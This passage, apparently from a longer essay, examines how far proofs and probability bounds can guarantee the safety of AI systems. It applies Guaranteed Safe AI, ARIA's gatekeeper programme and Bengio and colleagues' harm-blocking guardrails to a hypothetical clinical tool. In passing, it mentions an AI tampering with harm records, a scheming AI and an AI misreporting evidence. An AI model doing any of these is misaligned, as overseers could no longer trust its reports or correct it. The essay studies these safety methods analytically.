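A footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives a simple way to account for a world model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy, the rule by which an AI chooses its actions, is safe for n steps according to the model. Suppose also that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

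(1 − ε)^n.

If the world behaves as the model allows at every step, what happens is one of the cases the proof covers, so it is safe. The chance that the model is right is at least 1 − ε for the first step, at least (1 − ε)² for the first two steps, and at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for all n steps.

If each of the clinical tool's million consultations a year counts as one step, the model has to be extremely reliable. The last column uses the 3/ε rule from the first section.

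| ε | Probability of a safe year, at least | Error-free consultations needed to support ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.37 | 3 million (3 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.90 | 30 million (30 years) |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99 | 300 million (300 years) |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999 | 3 billion (3,000 years) |

Even the last row gives a weak guarantee by the operator's standards. The bound leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model goes wrong during the year, about twenty times the 1 in 20,000 chance of failure that the model predicts.

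The bound also requires ε to hold at every step, whatever has happened before. Suppose a model goes wrong exactly once a year, at a random consultation. At the start of the year, each consultation has a 1 in a million chance of being the one where it goes wrong, but the chance of a year without a model error is 0, not 0.37. If ε is only this kind of average, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε.

### What evidence could support ε?

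For a program running on well-understood hardware, an engineer may be able to use physics and records of hardware faults to argue for a tiny ε. This is harder for learned models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which a learned model comes with a measurable error. That is the right sort of evidence, but the measurement applies only to the conditions under which it was made. After reviewing 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't ensure safety, because errors can spread from one part of a system to another and lead to an unsafe decision.

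The bound is too low for parameter errors. Suppose the operator's model puts the rate of uncaught errors at 2 in a million consultations and the true rate is 6 in a million, so the model's probabilities are off by 4 in a million at every step. With ε = 0.000004 and a million steps, the bound gives a probability of at least 0.02 for a safe year. The actual probability of a safe year, meaning one with fewer than 10 errors, is about 0.92. The bound is so low because it counts any departure from the model as a safety failure, although most departures are harmless.

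Structural error does not fit a per-step rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that clinicians stop checking at the start of next year. The model is then either right about them all year or wrong about them all year. The probability that it is right throughout is 0.9, but treating this as an ε of 0.1 per consultation would give a bound of practically zero. Three million past consultations with attentive clinicians may support an ε of 1 in a million for attentive clinicians, but they are no evidence of whether clinicians will remain attentive. The operator needs the probability that the model has the right structure for the whole year, and cannot estimate it from one year's consultations, however many there are.

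The footnote works best where model errors are rare, separate events with a stable rate, as with random hardware faults. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "a very simple example", and their main proposal doesn't depend on it. They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small.

### Does every strategy have the same problem?

An obvious objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that the world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this would count against every approach to AI safety. Their argument has five steps:

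1. Any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world.
2. Those beliefs could be wrong.
3. A world model makes them explicit.
4. So the possibility of a wrong world model is no special objection to Guaranteed Safe AI.
5. If nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 is true of models that people can read, but a level 1 simulator's assumptions are hidden in millions of numerical parameters, much as level 0's are hidden in training data.

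Step 4 follows only in a weak sense. Every strategy rests on assumptions, but some need fewer or safer ones. If the operator sends each update to 1% of consultations first, a faulty update does little harm, even if nobody has modelled which faults might occur. This still assumes that somebody notices the fault within a week, but that is a much smaller assumption than having a complete account of how the tool can fail.

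Step 5 depends on what "accurate enough" means. If a crude model of a staged release counts, the step is almost trivially true and no longer supports building detailed models. If only a detailed model counts, the staged release is a counterexample, at least for that one kind of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This may be right about an AI that schemes, but it doesn't show that people could read and audit such a model. It also doesn't apply to accidents, which can cause widespread harm without anyone having an accurate model of the world, as when the CrowdStrike update crashed computers at airlines and hospitals.

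#### Does being explicit reduce error?

Writing assumptions down helps other people find mistakes, but someone still has to question the assumptions and find out whether they hold. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could challenge its first premise because DeepMind had stated it, and anyone who sees N × p × m can ask why m is constant.

Making a world model explicit helps least with whatever its writer has left out. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how their approach might apply to a medical diagnosis system. The world model in the sketch covers the human body and environmental causes of disease, but doesn't mention the doctor or patient who will act on the system's advice. The sketch is only a few lines long, and their example of a self-driving car does include models of people. Still, experts on the subject wrote this explicit world model, and it leaves out the people whose use of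 the advice determines whether the system is safe.

#### Does a proof invite too much trust?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, on which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification. They proved that the software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover parachutes, terrain or defective transistors. An article about the project that Dickson cites, "Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars", therefore overstates the result in its title. Dickson also cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, about half of which have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

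One headline doesn't show that engineers or regulators make the same mistake. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. The proofs were valid, but their assumptions about the hardware were wrong.

### The critics' case and the replies

Dickson's main objection is that a proof can only be about symbols and mathematical rules, not about a machine at work in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules, and even self-driving cars rely on world models that are rough approximations. Dickson's social example looks even harder to model. A developer might want to prove that a chatbot's answers will not spread misinformation, but a user could post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't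 know whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to specify, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used testing tool, makes a related point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince everyone that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter.

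A sceptic in a forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper argues that over-approximation, which is meant to deal with this, achieves little by itself. Suppose an AI writes code that may contain an unknown security hole. If the world model doesn't distinguish safe code from dangerous code, a conservative verifier has to reject all of it. So the developer needs a model that is already good at predicting the world, perhaps nearly as good as the AI. The operator of the clinical tool faces the same dilemma. If the model only lets m go up to 0.2, the guarantee may be unsound because real clinicians may miss more, but letting m go up to 1 makes the model sound and means the present tool can never pass.

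A defender in that discussion answers that the model only has to predict the quantities in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, given certain assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. The sceptic replies that almost anything in the world may affect the quantities in a more ambitious specification. Both are right about their own examples, since a bridge's strength depends on only a few things, while a clinician's attention depends on workload, sleep, habit and how well the tool has performed lately.

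Critics have also overstated their case. Dickson says the proposal's supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of 0%, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also accepts bounds on the probability of failure. Dickson also assumes that proving a virus harmless would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2025, supporters answered that a model can be true without being detailed. A verifier could reject every sequence that might produce a protein that lets the virus enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, because conservative checks usually reject some safe cases.

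The same supporters said that their approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They conceded that it did not look promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless individual differences average out. The clinical tool advises individual clinicians, so the two sides disagree less about it than the tone of the debate suggests. Differences between clinicians would average out over a million consultations, but a simultaneous decline in all clinicians' attention would not.

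Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, offers a different answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says engineers should design systems that people can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. This is a good reply to arguments that verifying software is impossible in general, but it works less well when the harm happens outside the system being designed. A commenter asks how anyone could prove that a program will never, through a series of innocent requests, set off an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet. The proof would need a description of everything the program could break.

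### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the outputs of other AI systems against a world model, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

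ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the abilities it needed anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

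The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects have received £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The main obstacle used to be the labour that proofs required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small, trusted program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

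As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining doubt is about the world model. Ammann says that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that help people examine them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in deployment. Each team therefore works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and one week to review the results. The independent team may find a false assumption that checking the proof would not reveal.

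ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, not because of its critics. Even so, it has moved the work to the area where a world model is easiest to write. The call covers attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. It excludes attacks that rely on misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical leaks from hardware or deceiving people. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by the call account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

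The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists healthcare and epidemiology as possible later applications, but says complex scientific models may require a different goal: having verifiers check that a model is consistent instead of correct. The operator's N × p × m would pass this check with m fixed at 0.1.

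## Bounds taken over many candidate models

Each guarantee in the previous section depends on one world model, but the operator of the clinical tool has no single model that everyone accepts. Suppose it instead keeps three, which differ only in the share of serious errors that clinicians miss. "Harm" here means that 10 or more serious errors get past clinicians in a year, so the safety claim fails.

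| Model | Share of errors missed | Expected uncaught errors a year | Probability of harm (rounded) | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 3 | 0.001 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| B | 21% | 4.2 | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| C | 36% | 7.2 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.05 |

A model's prior is its probability before the data come in, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the operator starts with equal priors and audits some consultations. The audit's result is 14 times as probable under A as under C, and 5 times as probable under B as under C, so the posteriors for A, B and C are 14/20, 5/20 and 1/20.

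### Average, worst case or credible worst case

The operator could average the three harm probabilities, using the posteriors as weights:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0132.

The operator could also use the highest of the three probabilities of harm, 0.2. If it tolerates a 1 in 50 chance of harm, the tool passes on the average but fails on the worst case, which is ten times that limit. The average is less reassuring than it looks, because about three quarters of it comes from model C, which the operator considers least likely.

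In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the problem with averaging by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives every member an equal vote, so if the correct member is in a minority that expects harm, the committee approves a harmful action. If the committee instead always follows the member who expects the most harm, it can never underestimate the risk.

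If the worst case covers every possible theory, one implausible theory that predicts harm can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the worst case only over theories that are still credible given the data. They want to use this bound in a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high.

To find the credible theories, rank them by posterior, highest first. The theory in position n stays in the set if

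P(n) ≥ α × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)],

where P(n) is its posterior and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Model A always stays. Model B stays if α is at most 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and model C stays if α is at most 0.05. So the bound is 0.01 at α = 0.1 and jumps to 0.2 at α = 0.05.

### What the bound guarantees

The theorem says that if

α < δ × (prior on the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one in the credible set, however long the data keep coming in. With a prior of 1/3 on each model, δ has to be more than 3α.

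| α | Credible set | Bound on harm | δ must exceed | Bound holds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | 0.001 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.01 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.03 | 97% |

The operator can therefore have a bound that meets its 1 in 50 limit, or a bound it can rely on, but not both.

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior on the true theory. If that theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that never rises on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 1 in 10, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting. Likewise, the chance that the posterior on the true theory ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long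 as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, so the true theory is in the credible set, which includes every theory with a posterior of at least α.

At α = 0.1 the set leaves out only model C, which has a posterior of 0.05, so the operator should be 95% sure that the true model is in the set today. The table's guarantee is only 70% because it has to hold whichever model is true and at every point in the future. If C is true, an unlucky run of data could push it out of the set at some point, and the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this is at most 30%.

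The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent, which is important for an AI whose actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses a rule that multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.01, so the rule picks C. After enough data, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the result gives no figure for how much data is enough.

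### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated gambling game. An agent chooses among the 10 arms of a machine, each with a known list of ten yes-or-no features. The agent has to work out which features add to the reward, and it starts by treating all 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities as equally likely. If a reward goes above a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This imitates cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

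With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes doing worse on both explosions and reward and sometimes better on both. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the credible worst case to the average.

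At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It still overestimated risk more often overall than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions, where they mattered less.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the machine explode when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, because the risk accumulates across actions. Twenty-five actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

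The number of candidates also affects how small α must be. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of about 0.001, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. At values that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. If α is above 1 in 1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### When the true theory is not a candidate

The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. The bandit experiment met this condition because the researchers drew the hidden rewards from the same 1,024 possibilities that the agent considered.

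Suppose clinicians stop checking the tool's advice altogether, which makes harm almost certain. None of the three models includes this possibility, so the highest probability of harm under any of them is only 0.2. A smaller α would not help, because it can only include more models from the existing list of candidates.

Bengio and colleagues do say what happens in this case if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. For a true distribution p and a candidate q, this is

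R(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log[p(x)/q(x)],

summed over every possible observation x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q gets worse at predicting data from p. No bound on harm comes with this result. A candidate can predict the observations well and still be badly wrong about harm. In the clinical example, few reported errors could mean an excellent tool or inattentive clinicians.

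The posterior may not even converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only candidates are two coins with equal and opposite biases. If one lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, 55 heads in 100 tosses brings the odds to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. A fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Someone who trusts the posterior would then be at least 98% sure of a false theory, and with more tosses would eventually become just as sure of the opposite one.

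A related problem arises even when the true theory is a candidate. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. If the records miss a case of harm, the wrong theory fits better. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping α small so that both theories stay in the set, and counting any tampering with the records as a harm in itself. The AI can then try to avoid the first instance of tampering. This would do little for the clinical tool, whose records are incomplete from the start.

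### A guarantee relative to the posterior

One way to include a correct model among the candidates is to consider almost every possible model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any causal model that someone could write in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length. The paper still has to assume that at least one of these models is correct, but this is much easier to believe when the class is so large than when it contains only three models of clinicians.

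However, a large class makes the 2024 bound almost useless. The prior in the 2026 paper falls exponentially with description length. If each extra bit halves it, a theory that needs 100 more bits starts with a prior about 10^30 times smaller, and α has to shrink by the same factor. The credible set would then include so many strange theories that at least one would probably predict harm from almost any action.

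The 2026 paper therefore proves something different. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, and describes an AI called the Scientist AI Predictor. The Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a prior and a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A "dangerous" Predictor is one whose answers would raise that risk above a set limit even behind the guardrail. The theorem states that

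probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The Predictors that training could begin with are grouped by their distance from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

The theorem follows quickly from these definitions, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many wrong judgements that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could do widespread damage only if the guardrail wrongly approved about 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the chance of each mistake were 1 in 100 and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure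 depends on it completely. A single wrong belief about what vulnerable people can cope with could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

The more basic limitation is that the theorem measures danger by the posterior, which represents what one can reasonably expect from the data and the prior, rather than by the true distribution, which describes how the world works. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They must also separately assume that a Predictor matching the posterior exactly would stay within the limit, because many individually acceptable answers could be harmful together.

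The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The clinical tool's main problem could easily be such a mistake. If the data contain no period in which clinicians stopped checking, the posterior may give a very low probability to their stopping, and an honest Predictor would report that the tool is safe. The theorem addresses the real concern that an AI will misreport what the evidence supports, but the evidence itself can still be misleading.

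### Sets of probabilities

Other approaches don't require anyone to list the complete truth. In imprecise probability, a person's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so each event has a lower and an upper probability. If the operator is sure only that clinicians miss between 10% and 20% of errors, it can say that the probability of harm is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 120, without deciding which values in the range are more likely. A common decision rule is to choose the option with the best worst case.

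Like the over-approximation in the previous section, such a set includes far more models than a short list would, because clinicians' checking can vary in any way within the range.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, combines this idea with learning. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The agent gives the hypotheses prior weights and updates them as data come in, but within each hypothesis it plans for the worst case. A hypothesis can therefore describe just one part of the world. For example, "clinicians miss at most 20% of errors" would be a complete hypothesis, even though it leaves out everything else about clinicians. To learn successfully, the agent needs at least one hypothesis to be true, but none has to describe the whole world. This condition is much weaker than the one in the 2024 bound, but it still fails if clinicians stop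 checking and every hypothesis rules that out.

### A penalty for distance

The economists Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have developed a way to account for models outside the set. They drop the usual assumption that the correct model is one of the candidates. They call someone who takes the worst case over a set of models "misspecification neutral", because that person ignores the possibility that every model in the set is wrong.

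Their alternative, which builds on work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, considers every possible probability distribution but gives less weight to those far from the candidates. They write it in terms of utility. In terms of harm, the most tractable version is

max over p of { E_p[harm] − λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Q is the set of candidate models, called "structured" because each has a scientific rationale. The distribution p can be anything, including one that no theory supports. E_p[harm] is the expected harm under p, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy defined above, so the second term penalizes p for how far it is from the nearest candidate. λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is infinite, only the candidates count, and the formula gives the ordinary worst case over Q. A smaller λ gives more weight to the possibility that all the candidates are wrong.

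For the clinical tool, let harm be the number of uncaught errors in a year, and let Q contain only the operator's original model, under which the expected number is 2. Under the worst p, the expected number is then 2 × e^(1/λ).

| λ | Expected errors under the worst p | Expected errors minus the penalty | Chance of picking the wrong model from one year's full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 2 | 2 | 50% |
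| 2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 18% |
| 0.62 | 10 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 0.7% |

The third column helps in comparing options, but it is not a limit on what can happen. At λ = 1 it is 3.4, but there would be about 20 errors if clinicians stopped checking. The operator can get a bound from the same mathematics by fixing a maximum distance from its model instead of a penalty. The expected total is at most 10 in every world within a relative entropy of 8.1 of the operator's model. Info-gap theory is also used to find how far the world can depart from a best estimate, but it doesn't use probabilities.

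### How large should the penalty be?

No formula gives the right λ. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use two penalties, one for doubts about how much weight each model deserves and one for doubts about the models themselves. They recommend varying both and looking at the resulting worst-case distributions. The operator could do this with the table above. If it thinks an average of 5.4 errors is possible but 14.8 is absurd, λ should be above 0.5 and close to 1.

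Data can also guide the choice. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, refer to detection error probabilities, meaning the chance of picking the wrong one of two models from a given amount of data. The last column of the table gives this chance for the original model and the worst p, assuming the operator has a complete count of one year's uncaught errors. At λ = 2 the two models are hard to tell apart, so it is reasonable to worry about the worst p. At λ = 0.5 a year's count would almost always show which one was right, and an operator that had already seen a year with two errors could stop worrying about an average of 14.8.

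But the operator has no such count, only clinicians' reports. The operator can never tell apart two models that predict the same reports, so detection error puts no lower limit on λ. The operator still can't make λ as small as possible, because, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) point out in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, allowing a model to be wrong in too many ways may leave little of value to say about the decision.

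The method can cover some causes of harm that nobody thought of. For example, the operator's model doesn't include updates. A model that adds a 1 in 10 chance of the faulty update from the first section, which would let about 19 extra errors through, has a relative entropy of about 2.7 from the operator's model, well inside the radius of 8.1. The method covers the update because the extra errors are part of the same yearly total. It would not count a harm outside that total, such as a leak of patient records, at any λ.

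A world where clinicians stop checking is much further away, at a relative entropy of about 28. That distance measures how clearly a full count of errors would reveal the change, not how likely the change is. If clinicians are likely to stop checking, a radius of 8.1 leaves out the case the operator most needs to consider.

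## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Credible sets, penalties and proofs all form part of some argument, and that argument may contain a mistake that none of them allows for. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They call the catastrophe X and write A for the statement that the report's argument is sound. The one in a billion is P(X|A), the chance of X if A is true. A decision needs P(X), the chance of X all things considered:

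P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw still adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

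The correction also applies to proofs that a disaster is impossible, because they set P(X|A) to zero but don't change the product for the case where the argument is wrong. It matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues find the usual split between model and parameter uncertainty too crude for estimating P(A), because it ignores slips in the arithmetic and failures of the underlying theory. In their scheme an argument is sound if its theory is adequate (T), the model built from the theory is adequate (M), and the calculation is correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics will do for an asteroid but not for an electron in an atom. They assume that slips are as likely in a good model as in a bad one, which gives

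P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin calculated from heat flow that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

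For the clinical tool, parameter, structural and scope errors all count against T or M. Calculation errors are separate. If the true error rate were 2 in 10,000 and someone typed an extra zero after the decimal point, the operator would report 2 expected errors a year instead of 20.

### How often arguments contain a flaw

Retractions roughly indicate P(not A). Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal can retract a paper only after somebody notices the problem.

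*Probing the Improbable* bases its error rate for simple calculations on hospitals, where staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of cases despite having every reason to get the answer right. It gives 1 error per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable estimate for more careful people with more time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

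These figures count different things. Many of the wrong statistics probably changed no conclusion, while a retraction usually means readers should no longer rely on the paper. Ord and colleagues know of no reliable figures for risk assessments. Still, this evidence gives no reason to treat the chance of a flaw as negligible compared with a probability of one in a billion.

### The colliders

Their main example comes from particle physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis put this risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space all the time. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb them and explode more often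 than astronomers observe.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.3%, which is far higher than 2 in a billion. The reasoning from cosmic rays did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

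As Ord and colleagues stress, experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument. But the conclusion still held after the correction, which suggests that P(X|not A) can be small even when P(not A) is not small.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN mostly feared that it would create black holes. Ord and colleagues start from an acceptable risk and calculate how unlikely a disaster would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of similar quality contained a serious error, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no substantive argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the existing safety report should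 not be the final safety assessment.

Whether that is persuasive depends on how one reads P(X|not A). *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same formula for safety cases, citing a 2018 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and describes the corresponding term as the risk "absent this argument". On that reading, a physicist who thought black holes were an outlandish worry before seeing any safety report could reasonably put P(X|not A) far below 0.15%. Such a low estimate is much harder to justify for AI systems that are already known to make mistakes.

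### The correction applied to the clinical tool

According to the operator's model, the chance that 10 or more serious errors get past clinicians in a year is about 1 in 20,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and a 20% chance of reaching the limit if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.00005 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01.

The answer is 1%, about 200 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If the claim allowed up to 10 errors, the model's figure would drop to about 8 in a million, but the answer would still be about 1%. The operator would gain almost nothing by refining the model's figure.

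Neither of the new numbers is extreme. If clinicians stop checking, the expected total is 20 and the limit will almost certainly be exceeded. So 20% is consistent with one in five of the ways the model could be wrong being that bad and the rest doing no harm. The faulty update from the first section, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, would by itself bring the total probability to about 10%.

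### Objections to the correction

The most obvious complaint is that both new numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody can estimate them accurately, but think crude values are enough to change how people see the risk. The table gives the chance of reaching the limit for a range of guesses.

| Chance the model is wrong | 5% chance of reaching the limit if wrong | 20% chance if wrong | 50% chance if wrong |
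|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

Even the smallest entry is more than ten times the model's 1 in 20,000. But if the operator tolerates a 1 in 50 chance of harm, reasonable guesses give results both above and below that limit. The formula is good enough to show that the operator shouldn't quote 1 in 20,000, but not to decide whether to use the tool.

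Doubt about the argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. But when the estimate is already tiny, it has almost no room to fall, so practically any value of P(X|not A) raises the total. Similarly, if an argument implies that an event is almost certain, doubting the argument will almost always lower the event's estimated probability.

The correction is itself an argument and may also be wrong, so the need for correction seems to have no end. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should accept the report's one in a billion. The 10% chance that they are right still brings the total to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. For the clinical tool, the same 90% doubt lowers the answer from 1% to about 0.1%, still about 20 times the model's figure.

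One objection is that the argument could justify alarm about anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for the pencil, but people will disagree about which mechanisms are plausible. The clinical tool is an easier case because experiments already show that people check less carefully when an AI is good. The operator should also apply the correction to the argument that patients are safer without the tool, since that argument may be wrong too.

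### Adding a second argument

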